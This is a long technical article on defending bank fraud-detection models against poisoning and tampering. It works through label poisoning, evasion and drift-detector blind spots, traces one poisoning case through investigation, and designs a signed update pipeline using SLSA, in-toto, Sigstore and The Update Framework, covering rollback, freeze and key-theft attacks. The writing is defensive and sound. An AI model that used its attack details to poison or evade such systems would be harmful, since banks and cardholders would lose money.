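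Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors, each used to trigger retraining of a decision tree. The 12 data streams covered subjects such as particle physics and network attacks, but not payments. As the share of labels changed at random rose from 5% to 25%, accuracy fell steadily and in many cases approached the level of guessing. Groups of false records did more harm, although they never made up more than about 2.5% of a stream. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, a neural network that gives less weight to records that poorly match its model of recent data, ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks.

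Those attacks are far larger than in the Italian bank-transfer simulation, where the thief contributed well under 0.1% of the records. The experiments are a good reason not to let a drift alarm trigger retraining automatically. But they measured whether the tree stayed accurate, not whether anyone could tell an attack from a real change, so they don't give investigators a way to do that.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) offers a partial way to tell manipulation from ordinary change, though for evasion rather than poisoning. When attackers adapt to a model, only the malicious examples change, and the change depends on which model is in use and makes that model worse. A holiday also changes honest purchases, and that change doesn't depend on the model. However, a bank can't check whether only the frauds have changed until it knows which payments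 are frauds.

### What window comparisons cannot see

Most drift detectors compare data from two periods, called windows, such as this week and last week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that the common ways of choosing these windows leave some changes undetectable, even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of difference. The choice of windows determines which changes are missed. In simulations with 500 runs per setting, the detectors missed the predicted changes in all but one case.

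The remedy is to combine detectors with different windows, because a change must then escape all of them:

missed by *A* and *B* together ⊆ (missed by *A*) ∩ (missed by *B*).

A bank could compare today with yesterday, with the same weekday last month, and with a fixed period from last year. Hinder and colleagues also note that methods that look for any change inside a single window don't have this weakness.

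For card payments the threat is probably small. To exploit such a blind spot, an attacker would have to steer the overall mix of payments over time, which a few thieves among a million daily payments cannot do. A dishonest merchant might manage it within one small segment. Blind spots can also be useful. In data from a water network, Hinder and colleagues found that one-day windows flagged every weekend, while one-week windows mainly flagged the leak they were looking for.

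### Approving some suspicious payments on purpose

To find out why decisions changed, a bank needs to know which decisions were right, but declined payments never get labels showing whether they were fraudulent. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), it is common to label blocked payments as fraud anyway when training later models. If false disputes had taught a model to decline one shop's customers, those labels would pass the error on to later models indefinitely.

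The bank can get the missing labels from a control group, a small random share of payments that it approves whatever their score. In Manapat's example from Stripe, the system lets through 5% of the payments it would have blocked, so each one represents 20. Of 5,000 such payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among all 100,000 high-scoring payments. Another 10,000 frauds have low scores, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

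The bank that flags 2,798 payments in a million, 800 of them fraudulent, would let through about 140 of the flagged payments, including 40 frauds. At €100 per fraud, that costs €4,000 per million payments. After one day, the bank could estimate only that the model had flagged between about 550 and 1,050 frauds. Manapat suggests approving many payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. But an approved payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of approval then counts as 10,000 payments, so a single one can distort the whole estimate.

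The random choice should apply to a card for a whole day, not to each attempt. Otherwise a thief who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting through. Manapat gives a statistical reason for the same rule, which is that repeated attempts by one person aren't independent.

The ethical problem is that the bank lets someone steal from a customer when it could have prevented the theft. In a shop the goods are gone at once, while an online merchant may still be able to cancel the order. But 100 of the 140 people are honest customers whom the bank would otherwise have turned away at the till. Approving these payments seems defensible if the bank caps the amounts, monitors the payments itself, and refunds victims before they have to complain. It would be hard to defend on a large scale, and *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) argues that completely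 random labelling is not feasible in a real system.

Checking only the most suspicious cases is cheaper, but *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which concerns fraudulent claims, warns that this can keep a model from learning correctly. A control group also does not reveal frauds that cardholders overlook, so the bank should phone some of the people in it.

### Comparing with an older model

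A bank can keep an older model, trained on data whose disputes have had time to arrive, and let it score current payments without acting on the result. Solozobov reports that Adyen runs such "ghost" models to detect divergence. If *N*<sub>old</sub> and *N*<sub>new</sub> are the numbers of payments that each model declines, the total change splits into two parts:

*N*<sub>new</sub>(now) − *N*<sub>old</sub>(before) = [*N*<sub>old</sub>(now) − *N*<sub>old</sub>(before)] + [*N*<sub>new</sub>(now) − *N*<sub>old</sub>(now)].

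The first bracket is the effect of changing the payments while keeping the model the same, and the second is the effect of changing the model while keeping the payments the same. A holiday therefore shows up mainly in the first bracket, and a poisoned update mainly in the second.

Disagreement between a new model and an older one doesn't prove manipulation, because an improved model should also disagree with an outdated one. At eBay, Qu and colleagues gave a language model both newer and older risk scores and had it write the rule for learning from blocked payments. The final code ignored the older scores, with a comment that they would add "stale-model noise". Agreement doesn't rule out manipulation either, since both models may have learned from the same false labels. Comparing the models is therefore useful for finding payments to examine, but it can't show which model is right.

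### Tracing a decision to training records

The next step is to see where the changed decisions occur. If five shops normally account for 8% of a segment's declines but 80% of the changed decisions, something specific to those shops is probably involved. It may be a dishonest merchant, but it may also be a new terminal that sends one field in a different format.

The bank can then test whether particular training records caused the change. Let *s*(*x*; *D*) be the score of payment *x* after training on data *D*. The effect of a group of records *G* is

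Δ<sub>*G*</sub>(*x*) = *s*(*x*; *D*) − *s*(*x*; *D* without *G*).

If Δ is negative, the group lowered the score. With boosted trees, good candidates for *G* are recent records that share many leaves with the changed payments. Training usually involves some randomness, so the bank should repeat it a few times, and also remove an equally large group of other records to see how much that changes the score. Lin and colleagues deleted records from boosted trees without full retraining, which would make this faster, provided the bank knows which records went into each model. None of the studies discussed here tested such tracing on card payments.

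A large change in the score when records are removed doesn't prove that those records are false. In the earlier cell, removing the 60 mislabelled frauds returns the score to 20%, but removing any 60 of the 220 payments recorded as legitimate would do the same, so identifying the false records requires asking the cardholders which purchases were theirs.

| Cause | Older model on the same payments | Where changed decisions or losses fall | Effect of removing recent training records |
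|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday or sale | Decides much the same | Many shops | Little |
| Faulty input data | Decides much the same if it uses that data | Often one supplier or software version | Little |
| New fraud method | Usually misses it too | Wherever the thieves shop | Little |
| Genuine improvement | Disagrees | Anywhere | Old decisions return, but cardholders confirm the purchases |
| Poisoned labels | Disagrees, unless its own data were poisoned | Often a few shops or accounts | Old decisions return, and cardholders deny the purchases |

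### A worked investigation

Suppose a bank retrains its model every week and installs a new version on a Monday. One segment, evening purchases at electronics shops in one region, has 7,000 payments a week, of which the bank normally declines 140. In its first week, the new model declines only 70. This drop is large enough to trigger an alarm even with the Bonferroni correction. If 29% of the 70 payments no longer declined are fraudulent, at €350 each, about €7,100 is at risk.

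The investigators first check the simple explanations. There was no holiday or sale, amounts and card histories look normal, and the nightly replay through a trusted copy shows that the servers run the approved model.

They then rescore the week's payments with a model from two months earlier, which would have declined 136 of them. Four of the 70 missing declines are therefore due to differences in the payments, and the other 66 are due to the new model.

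The new model's additional approvals in this segment don't appear to be an improvement. Over the previous 12 weeks, the control group included 84 payments from this segment that the bank would otherwise have declined, and 25 were fraudulent, so the old declines were reasonable. The new model has also accepted 72 payments that the old one would have declined. Cardholders have already reported 19 of these as fraud, whereas at the usual rate of one in 1,000 there would most likely have been none.

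Sixty of the 72 were at the same five shops. The shops use different terminals and acquirers, so a shared technical fault is unlikely. The training data contains 400 purchases at these shops from the two days before the cut-off, compared with a normal number of about 160. Most were slightly cheaper than the purchases the older model declined, which is why it had accepted them.

When the bank trained the model, cardholders had reported only 50 of the 400 purchases as fraud, and the rest counted as legitimate. Retraining without the 400 restores 57 of the 60 declines, whereas removing 400 purchases at other electronics shops restores three. Cardholders have since reported 210 of the 400 as fraud, and retraining with the corrected labels restores 58 declines.

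The investigators can now be confident that false labels changed the decisions, but much less confident that anyone intended this. A gang that only wanted the goods could have robbed the five shops on those two days, and the bank would still have trained on the labels too early. If the thieves had picked their days at random, about one such spree in seven would have ended at the cut-off, so the timing is weak evidence of intent. The same pattern before three retrainings in a row would happen by chance only once in 343 times, so it would be much stronger evidence of a plan.

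The bank can act before it knows the motive. It can restore the previous model, correct the 160 labels, wait longer before it counts a purchase as legitimate, and add these payments to the tests that every new model must pass before release. The five shops need a separate inquiry, because the bank can't tell from payment data alone whether their owners took part.

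## Designing a secure update pipeline

In the investigation just described, the bank discovered the false labels only after its new model had scored a week of payments. An update pipeline is the series of steps that turn payment data into a model on the live servers, and a check at each step can catch many problems before they affect customers. Suppose a bank that processes a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, is preparing version 42 of its fraud model. Version 41 misses 200 of the fraudulent payments each day.

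### From payment data to a candidate model

The bank first copies the payments, labels and card histories it will train on into a read-only snapshot, hashes every file, and gives the hashes to a separate team. If someone later changes a label in the snapshot, the hashes no longer match. The snapshot keeps any false labels already in the data, so the bank has to screen the data and wait for fraud reports before taking it. The bank also sets aside the test payments on a system that the training team can't write to. Otherwise one intruder could both poison the training data and delete the test cases that would reveal the effect.

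The bank trains the model on a machine started fresh for each job, with no internet access and a fixed list of libraries, each identified by its hash. Such a list would have blocked the malicious scanner release that LiteLLM's pipeline installed automatically in March, but it doesn't help if a library was already malicious when the bank approved it.

The training platform also produces a provenance record, a statement of who built the model, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines three levels of trust in such records:

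| Build level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as using the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | The build platform creates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | In addition, builds can't influence one another, and the steps of a build can't reach the signing key | Changes during the build |

At level 1, anyone can easily forge the record. Level 3 is worth the effort for model training because the training code runs many outside libraries, and any library that could reach the signing key could sign a false record.

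A provenance record helps only if someone compares it with what the bank expected. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attackers pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository. An accurate provenance record would have named that repository, so a program that accepted only builds from the real one could have rejected the release. These records are useful even if a bank's permissions already restrict who can release a model. SLSA argues that such permissions are almost impossible to get right and keep right, which seems fair given how often attackers get in with working staff accounts.

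While SLSA's build levels concern a single build, in-toto, an open-source framework, covers the whole sequence of steps. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, the project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files each may use and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it. A final check confirms that the right party signed every step and that the files follow the layout's rules. The bank can thus require that the model it tested is the one that training produced. But in-toto records only the files that the user lists, and its rules allow any file that the layout doesn't forbid, so a training script could also read a second table of labels without this being recorded.

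The bank could also train the model twice on independent platforms and compare the hashes of the resulting models, provided both runs use the same random numbers and perform the arithmetic identically. A difference would reveal tampering on one platform. The comparison would not detect poisoned training data, because both platforms would produce the same poisoned model. SLSA also warns that platforms running the same software may share a weakness.

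Provenance records are also useful after an incident. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the Open Source Security Foundation's working group on AI, describes combining them in a tool called GUAC. When someone marks a dataset as unusable, the tool lists every model trained on it. The bank that found 160 false labels could use such a list to see at once which model versions were trained on them.

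### Testing and approval

People who did not train the candidate model test it on the set-aside payments. They measure recall and false positives in each segment, replay the frauds from earlier incidents, and list the decisions that differ from version 41's. These tests should expose a raised threshold or a merchant exemption, but they won't expose a backdoor if nobody has thought to test its trigger.

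The testers then sign the results together with the model's hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has a certain property, such as a test score. A server can require all three before loading a model and can also apply its own rules, such as rejecting pickle files.

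Two people must approve the release. SLSA cites SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange where a contractor with access to the code added a change that redirected money to himself. A second reviewer could have caught it. A change to a fraud model is harder to review because nobody can judge hundreds of decision trees by reading them, so the approvers need a short list of what changed, including the data's cut-off date, the libraries, the settings, and the segments where the new model's decisions differ most from the old one's.

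One intruder can obtain both approvers' access tokens, so each approver should confirm the release with a physical security key. This makes it much harder to impersonate both of them remotely, but it doesn't help if the approvers collude or both trust the same falsified test report.

### One signature for the whole package

OpenSSF Model Signing is a format for signing all the files of a model together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. The signing program hashes each file and signs the complete list of names and hashes:

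σ = Sign(name<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>; …; name<sub>*n*</sub>, *h*<sub>*n*</sub>).

The signature goes into a separate file. To verify the package, the server checks the signature with the public key, hashes every file again and compares the results with the list of hashes. For a fraud model, this list should cover the whole model package, including the thresholds and the exemption list, so that verification also fails if a setting has been changed.

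Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, people could mix signed files that don't belong together. An intruder could combine the new parameters with last year's exemption list, and every signature would still be valid. The server should also refuse any file that isn't on the signed list of files, since that file might contain code.

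The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the model again just before loading it. The bank can therefore have the training platform sign a list of the candidate model's hashes immediately after training, and have the approvers sign the same list later. Swapping the model in the registry before the tests would then invalidate the platform's signature.

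The tools are usable but still changing. By July 2026, OpenSSF had released version 1.1, which supports hardware security keys, but had not yet added dataset signing. Each signature file holds only one claim, so a model with a long history may need dozens of files. OpenSSF wants to combine them in version 2. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but someone could then delete a line, such as one recording a bad test result. A bank can reduce this risk by having its servers require a fixed set of claims and treat a missing one as a failure.

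### Short-lived keys and public records

Anyone who copies a long-lived signing key can sign models until the bank notices. Keeping the key in a hardware module that never releases it makes copying much harder, although an intruder might still get the module to sign a model.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training job proves its identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. This leaves little for a thief to steal, but an intruder who can impersonate the training job can also obtain a certificate.

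For that reason, Sigstore also stores each signature and certificate in a transparency log, a list to which new entries can be added but from which nobody can remove one unnoticed. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. Changing any entry changes that final value. To prove that an entry is among a million others, the operator needs to supply only about

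log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) ≈ 20

hashes. If the bank's servers accept only models with such a proof, an insider can't release one without leaving an entry.

The log doesn't block anything, so the bank needs a program that compares new entries with its release calendar. If the bank planned one release on Monday and the log contains two, someone has to find out why. The bank would probably prefer a private log, because a public one would show criminals when the bank replaces its models. People outside the release team should run the private log and keep copies of its final value elsewhere, or an insider might be able to rewrite the history.

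### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that a model file has not changed since it was signed, but not that the model's training was free of tampering or that it behaves as intended. The signer may also have stolen the key. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness. If the testers sign a recall of 80%, the signature ties them to that figure, but they may have measured it badly or lied.

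A correctly signed model may also be sent to the wrong system. *RFC 9124*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document on firmware updates, describes an attacker who sends a device genuine firmware meant for another type of device. Similarly, a server in Germany could receive a properly signed model meant for Brazil. The bank can prevent this by including the intended country and system in the signed list and having the server check them.

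A signature alone doesn't prove that a model is current. If the bank withdraws version 35 because thieves have learned to evade it, that version's signature is still valid.

### Delivering the update

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, addresses old versions and stolen keys. Its designers began work in 2009, after two of them had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys:

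| Role | What it signs | Where the keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that count for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of files that servers may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot list | Online, because a program signs it again at short intervals |

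Each signed list has a version number and an expiry date. Before installing version 42, a scoring server goes through five steps:

1. It starts from a root list that it received when the bank set it up, and looks for newer ones. Each new root list needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones.
2. It downloads the timestamp list and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
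3. It downloads the snapshot list, makes the same checks, and confirms that the hash matches the one in the timestamp list.
4. It downloads the targets list, makes the same checks, and confirms that the version number matches the one in the snapshot list.
5. It downloads the model package and compares its size and hash with the targets list.

The version numbers stop rollback attacks. If the server has already accepted list 42, it refuses list 35, however genuine the signature.

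Expiry dates expose what the specification calls a freeze attack. An attacker who controls the distribution server could keep sending old lists so that the scoring servers never detect version 42. If each timestamp list is valid for 24 hours, the servers detect the problem within a day. They still can't get the update, because The Update Framework can't prevent someone from blocking the connection, but the bank knows that something is wrong.

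Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these constantly renewed signatures "by far the most controversial part" of the design, because they address a rather narrow threat. That threat is plausible for a fraud model, since thieves who have learned to evade one version would benefit from every extra day it stays in use. But expiry can also cause failures, as it did when a certificate expired on Verifone terminals. When the list expires, the server should therefore stop accepting updates and raise an alarm, but the current model should stay in use.

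The snapshot list ensures that the server accepts only combinations of versions that the bank published. Suppose different teams maintain the model and the exemption list, so each has its own targets list. Without the snapshot list, an attacker could send the new model with an old exemption list.

### When someone steals a key

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is online, but a thief can do little with it except keep renewing the timestamp for an old snapshot, which hides new releases until that snapshot expires. To make servers install a different model, an attacker would need enough targets keys to sign a new list of models and would have to get that list into a signed snapshot and timestamp.

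A thief with the timestamp key could also sign a list with a very high version number, so that servers later reject genuine lists as too old. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root role replaces the stolen key, and the servers then delete their saved timestamp and snapshot lists.

Requiring several signatures protects the more powerful roles. Suppose a role has three keys and needs two signatures. If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that someone steals at least two is

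3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

compared with 1% for a single key. Requiring all three signatures would be safer still against theft, but then losing one key would block releases until the root role replaced it. The calculation fails if all three keys are in the same office safe.

The root keys matter most, so the bank uses them only to replace other keys. If one root key is stolen, the remaining holders sign a new list of trusted keys that leaves it out. If thieves steal enough root keys to sign a valid list themselves, the bank can no longer repair the system through the update channel and has to install new root keys by hand. This might take a day for a few dozen servers but could take months for terminals in shops.

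Coding errors can also undermine a sound design. Cybersecurity Help, a database of software flaws, lists a Go implementation of The Update Framework that performed rollback checks incorrectly for every role except root, so an attacker could force clients back to older software. A bank should therefore regularly send its own servers old, expired and mixed packages and confirm that the servers reject them. Someone could also swap the package after it is checked but before it is loaded, which the IETF lists as a separate threat. Verifying the copy in memory removes most of this risk.

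The full system may be more than a bank needs for twenty servers in its own data centres. A signed package with a version number, an expiry date and two approvers' signatures would give most of the benefit. The four roles make more sense for thousands of terminals, or for a vendor that sends models to many banks. *Tool release metadata v1*, from Morphir, an open-source project in the financial industry, uses the framework to secure releases of Morphir's own tools.

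### Returning to an earlier model

Rollback protection also blocks rollbacks the bank wants to make. If version 42 turns out to be poisoned, the bank will want to restore version 41 within minutes, but its servers are designed to reject anything older than 42.

The bank can return to an old model by reissuing it under a new version number. For example, it can list the files of version 41 as version 43, sign the new list, and release it. In The Update Framework, version checks apply to the signed lists and not to the model files, so a new targets list can name an old file. An attacker can't do the same without the signing keys.

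Returning to an older model requires a new signature, so someone has to be available to sign at any hour. The bank could sign a release containing the old model in advance, but anyone who stole it could force the bank back to that model. It is safer for each signed list to name both the current model and one permitted fallback, which the servers keep ready. Two people on duty can then order the switch without the offline keys. An intruder who took over both accounts could roll the model back only one version.

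Before reissuing version 41, the bank should check that it still works with the current feature calculations. It should also correct the false labels, or version 44 will have the same problem. Staff also need to practice reissuing an earlier version. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and filters traffic for many websites, found that an outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to repair it. The company created emergency access to 18 key services and tested the procedure with more than 200 staff.

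### Quick updates and slow reviews

Careful review takes days, but a new fraud method can cause large losses in hours. Cloudflare faced a similar conflict with a machine-learning model that detects bots. Because attackers change their tactics quickly, a program rebuilt the model's list of features every five minutes and sent it to the whole network at once.

On 18 November 2025, after a change in database permissions, the program that lists the features for Cloudflare's bot-detection model produced many duplicates. The list exceeded the limit of 200 features, although the model normally used about 60 (Cloudflare, 2025). Requests failed with an error on servers with newer software, while servers with older software gave every request a score of zero. That score marked requests as coming from bots, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors. Engineers restored an earlier file,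 and traffic was mostly back to normal after about three hours. In a fraud model where a low score means low risk, the same fault would have approved every payment.

Cloudflare now releases such changes in stages, monitors their effects, and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. A payment company could do the same and still react quickly to fraud by keeping a separate fast route for narrow emergency rules. One person could add such a rule immediately, for example to decline gift-card purchases above €200 at one chain, but the servers would enforce limits. Emergency rules could add declines but not exempt anyone. Together they could affect at most 500 of the million daily payments, and each would expire after three days unless a second person renewed it.

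An intruder could abuse the emergency rules to turn away up to 500 customers a day, but would gain little money from it. The rules are also cruder than a model and will decline some honest customers. These drawbacks seem acceptable because the rules allow time for a slow review of the model itself.

### Terminals that miss updates for weeks

Terminals in shops receive software, keys and settings for their fixed rules, and some are switched off for months. A terminal in a ski hut, for example, might still have software version 12 from April when it restarts in December. By then, version 20 is current and version 15 has a known security flaw. If an attacker on the hut's network offers version 15, the terminal's version check passes because 15 is higher than 12.

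The IETF describes this attack and recommends expiry dates against it. A terminal with a correct clock will refuse version 15 if it expired in July. But if the terminal's battery has run down, its clock may still show April, and The Update Framework lists wrong clocks as an open question. The terminal should therefore request the time from a trusted server before checking the expiry date, and include a nonce, as in attestation, so that it can detect an old reply.

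The terminal's root keys may also be out of date. It can catch up by downloading every root list it has missed, in order, and checking that each is signed by enough of the keys in the previous list, so the operator must keep all old root lists available. Until the terminal is up to date, it could refuse offline payments and send every payment to the issuer, whose fraud model doesn't depend on the terminal's software.

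### When verification fails

If version 42 of the model fails verification, the server should normally keep using version 41. Cloudflare also falls back to the last good configuration, and chooses between letting traffic through and blocking it only if that configuration is missing. The Update Framework leaves the decision to the operator.

The harder case is a server with no valid model, perhaps because its disk is damaged. Another server should take over, but suppose none can for an hour. In that time the bank receives about 42,000 payments, of which 42 are fraudulent. The model would have stopped about 33 of the fraudulent ones.

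| Response | Effect in one hour |
|---|---|
| Keep the previous model | Perhaps one or two extra frauds |
| Approve everything | About 33 extra frauds, or €3,300 at €100 each |
| Decline everything | About 42,000 honest customers turned away |

Fixed rules are a sensible compromise between declining everything, which looks unreasonable on these numbers, and approving everything, which is dangerous if criminals can cause the failure themselves. A gang with 5,000 working cards could take €500,000 in that hour by charging €100 to each. Under fixed rules, the bank might approve chip-and-PIN purchases up to €50, allow each card two payments an hour, and decline the rest. Since these rules are simple, the server can keep a signed copy that almost never changes.

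The bank should also limit how long the server keeps using the old model after an update fails. Otherwise, an attacker who can make every update fail verification can hold the bank on version 41 indefinitely. A single failure should alert staff, and after a few weeks someone should have to decide whether the old model is still good enough. The server must never fall back silently, which is what LiteLLM did with its outdated price list.

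### Shadow scoring

Even a verified model may behave badly, so the bank introduces it gradually. In shadow scoring, version 42 scores every live payment but version 41 still makes the decisions, so no customer notices if version 42 crashes, responds too slowly or scores every payment zero. This runs for a full week to cover working days and the weekend.

Shadow scoring is also good at finding local changes because both models score the same payments. In the earlier investigation, the new model approved 72 purchases that the old one would have declined, while only six changed in the other direction. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a trillion times. With shadow scoring, the bank would have seen this imbalance before the new model approved any payments.

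Shadow scoring would not have shown whether the 72 approvals were mistakes, because version 41 declined those payments and they never got labels. It can show which extra frauds a new model would catch, because version 41 approved those payments and cardholders reported them. But it can't directly show which frauds the new model would newly miss, which are the ones a poisoned model lets through. To find those, the bank has to use its control group or phone the cardholders.

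### From 1% to all payments

Next, the bank uses version 42 to decide 1% of payments, then 10%, then all of them. It should use a secret key to assign cards to the groups at random. It should also keep each card in its group throughout a stage, for the same reason as in the control group. Cloudflare tests new software on its employees' traffic first. A bank could start with its employees' cards too, but thieves probably use too few of those cards for the test to reveal much about missed fraud.

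How many payments does the bank need to notice that version 42 misses more fraud? Let *r* be the ratio of the new rate of missed fraud to the old one. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, the group must be large enough that version 41 would have produced about

μ = ((1.645 + 0.84√*r*) / (*r* − 1))²

reported frauds in it. Version 41 misses 200 frauds per million payments. If cardholders have reported a share *q* of them so far, the number of payments needed is μ / (0.0002*q*). On the delays measured at one bank, *q* is about 30% after a day. After ten days it might be 80%.

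| Rise in missed fraud | Payments needed, waiting one day for reports | Payments needed, waiting ten days | Days to collect the latter at 1% | Days to collect the latter at 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 134,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 477,000 | 179,000 | 18 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.7 million | 1.0 million | 103 | 10 |
| 10% | 10.6 million | 4.0 million | 399 | 40 |

These figures are slightly optimistic for small groups, and also because one stolen card often produces several frauds. Even so, a bank that replaces its model every week can't establish that a new version misses 10% more fraud before the next one arrives. In the early stages it can catch only large failures, as in this plan:

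| Stage | Payments decided by version 42 | Stop if |
|---|---:|---|
| Shadow, 7 days | 0 | Scores arrive too late, or declines in any segment change without a good explanation |
| 1%, 2 days | 20,000 | It declines fewer than 34 or more than 78 payments, or cardholders report five missed frauds |
| 10%, 3 days | 300,000 | Cardholders report 35 missed frauds |
| 100% | All | Losses or the control group show a clear deterioration |

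At 1%, the bank expects about 56 declines in two days if version 42 is as strict as version 41. It also expects about four missed frauds, of which cardholders may have reported one. If version 42 misses no more fraud than version 41, the probability of five or more reports is about 0.4%. The probability rises to 5% if version 42 misses twice as much fraud, and to 97% if it misses ten times as much.

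At the 10% stage, the bank expects 60 missed frauds in three days, of which perhaps 20 will have been reported by the end of that period. With a limit of 35 reported frauds, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of missed fraud and a 20% chance of detecting a 50% increase. A model that doubled missed fraud would cost an extra €200 a day at the 1% stage, €2,000 at 10% and €20,000 at full release, again assuming €100 per fraud.

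A small, targeted attack barely changes these totals. In the earlier investigation, cardholders reported 19 extra frauds in a week. For a bank that misses 200 frauds a day, that is a rise of 1.4%, and detecting it in the total would take about 160 million payments, or more than five months of traffic. Comparing decisions segment by segment in shadow scoring is therefore a better defence against poisoning than watching overall losses. An attacker with a backdoor can also wait to use the trigger until the model decides all payments.

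The plan takes 12 days, so a bank that retrains weekly would need to overlap its releases, with version 43 in shadow while version 42 is at 10%. Cloudflare routinely overlaps releases of one of its systems and started more than 50 of them in a single week. After version 42 is fully released, version 41 should keep scoring in shadow. When cardholders report frauds that version 42 approved, the bank can then see how many version 41 would have declined, a figure it did not have before the release.

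### Attacks and controls

The last column of the table lists what can still go wrong when the controls work as intended.

| Attack | Main controls | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Almost none in the pipeline; frequent retraining and emergency rules help | Payments that look like a customer's normal spending |
| Poisoned labels | Waiting for fraud reports, tests by segment, shadow scoring | Frauds that nobody reports |
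| Changes to stored training data | Frozen and hashed snapshot | Changes made before the snapshot |
| Backdoor from training data | Data screening, review of rare branches | A trigger that nobody tests |
| Tampered library or training code | Fixed library hashes, isolated training, provenance records | A library that was malicious when the bank approved it |
| Model swapped after training | One signature over the whole package, verified at loading | Changes in memory after the check |
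| Altered threshold or exemption list | Including settings in the signature, two approvers | Approvers who collude or trust a false report |
| Rollback | Version numbers | Faulty checks, terminals with wrong clocks |
| Withheld update | Expiry dates and an alarm | A delay until the expiry date, or a blocked connection |
| Mixed versions | Signed snapshot list | A bad combination that the bank itself published |
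| Stolen signing key | Several signatures, offline root keys, transparency log | Theft of enough keys at once |
| Deliberately caused failure | Previous model, then fixed rules with low limits | Small frauds within those limits |

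## What payment and financial rules require

A bank could skip most steps in such a pipeline unless a rule or contract requires them. Several sets of rules apply, but they mostly concern stolen card data, outages and lending. None of the binding rules that cover card fraud models mentions poisoned training data.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PCI PTS POI | Terminal makers | In force through card-industry contracts |
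| PCI MPoC | Providers of payment apps for merchants' phones | In force through card-industry contracts |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data | In force through card-industry contracts |
| PCI principles on AI | Nobody | Guidance |
| US guidance on model risk | Nobody directly; meant mainly for large banks | Guidance, replaced in April 2026 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and payment companies in the EU | Law, applies since January 2025 |
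| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Law; reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of listed systems, which do not include card fraud models | Law; duties for listed systems from December 2027 |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | Nobody | Voluntary |

### Terminals and phones

The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council writes the industry's standards, but the card networks enforce them through their contracts with issuers and acquirers, who pass the obligations on to merchants and suppliers.

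The standard for terminals is PTS POI (PIN Transaction Security, Point of Interaction). Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), a terminal must cryptographically verify updates to its firmware, applications and configuration, and reject any that fail. It must also test its own integrity when it starts and at least once a day.

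Version 7.0 followed in May 2025 with 59 changed requirements. Malone (2025), in *Just Published*, lists a minimum strength of 128 bits for the keys that authenticate firmware, so a forger would need about 2<sup>128</sup> guesses. The new version also allows third-party applications, such as those from app stores, so more companies can supply software that runs beside the payment program. According to Ingenico (2026), the new version affects terminal makers first, because new products need approval against it. Many terminals already in shops were approved under an older version.

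The standard for merchants' phones is MPoC (Mobile Payments on COTS, or commercial off-the-shelf devices). Jamieson's *Mobile Payments Update* (2022) names three kinds of product that the PCI Security Standards Council lists: the software, the attestation and monitoring service, and the complete solution. Keysight's *PCI MPoC Certification Services* explains that only a listing as a complete solution allows live payments, so a vendor can't leave out the monitoring. Version 1 of the standard is still current. The Council's *MPoC SDK Integration Report v1.1 for PCI MPoC v1.x Now Available* (2026) announces a May 2026 update to the report form for apps that build in a listed payment software development kit (SDK).

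Both standards make falsified input harder. Neither covers a fraud model on an issuer's server.

### Servers and software

The standard that can apply to such a server is PCI DSS, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2025). It applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data. Every change to a production system needs a stated reason, an assessment of its effect on security, approval by an authorised person, a test, and a way to return the system to a secure state if the change fails. The company also needs a tool, usually called file-integrity monitoring, that alerts staff to unauthorised changes in critical files and compares those files at least once a week.

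A weekly comparison would usually miss a change that an intruder reverses within a day. The standard also defines critical files as usually ones that don't change regularly, and a model that the bank replaces every Monday doesn't fit that definition well. The company decides which of its own application files count as critical. If it includes the model but compares each version with last week's, every release sets off an alert, and staff will soon ignore the alerts. Comparing the file with the hash of the approved release avoids this, but the standard doesn't require it.

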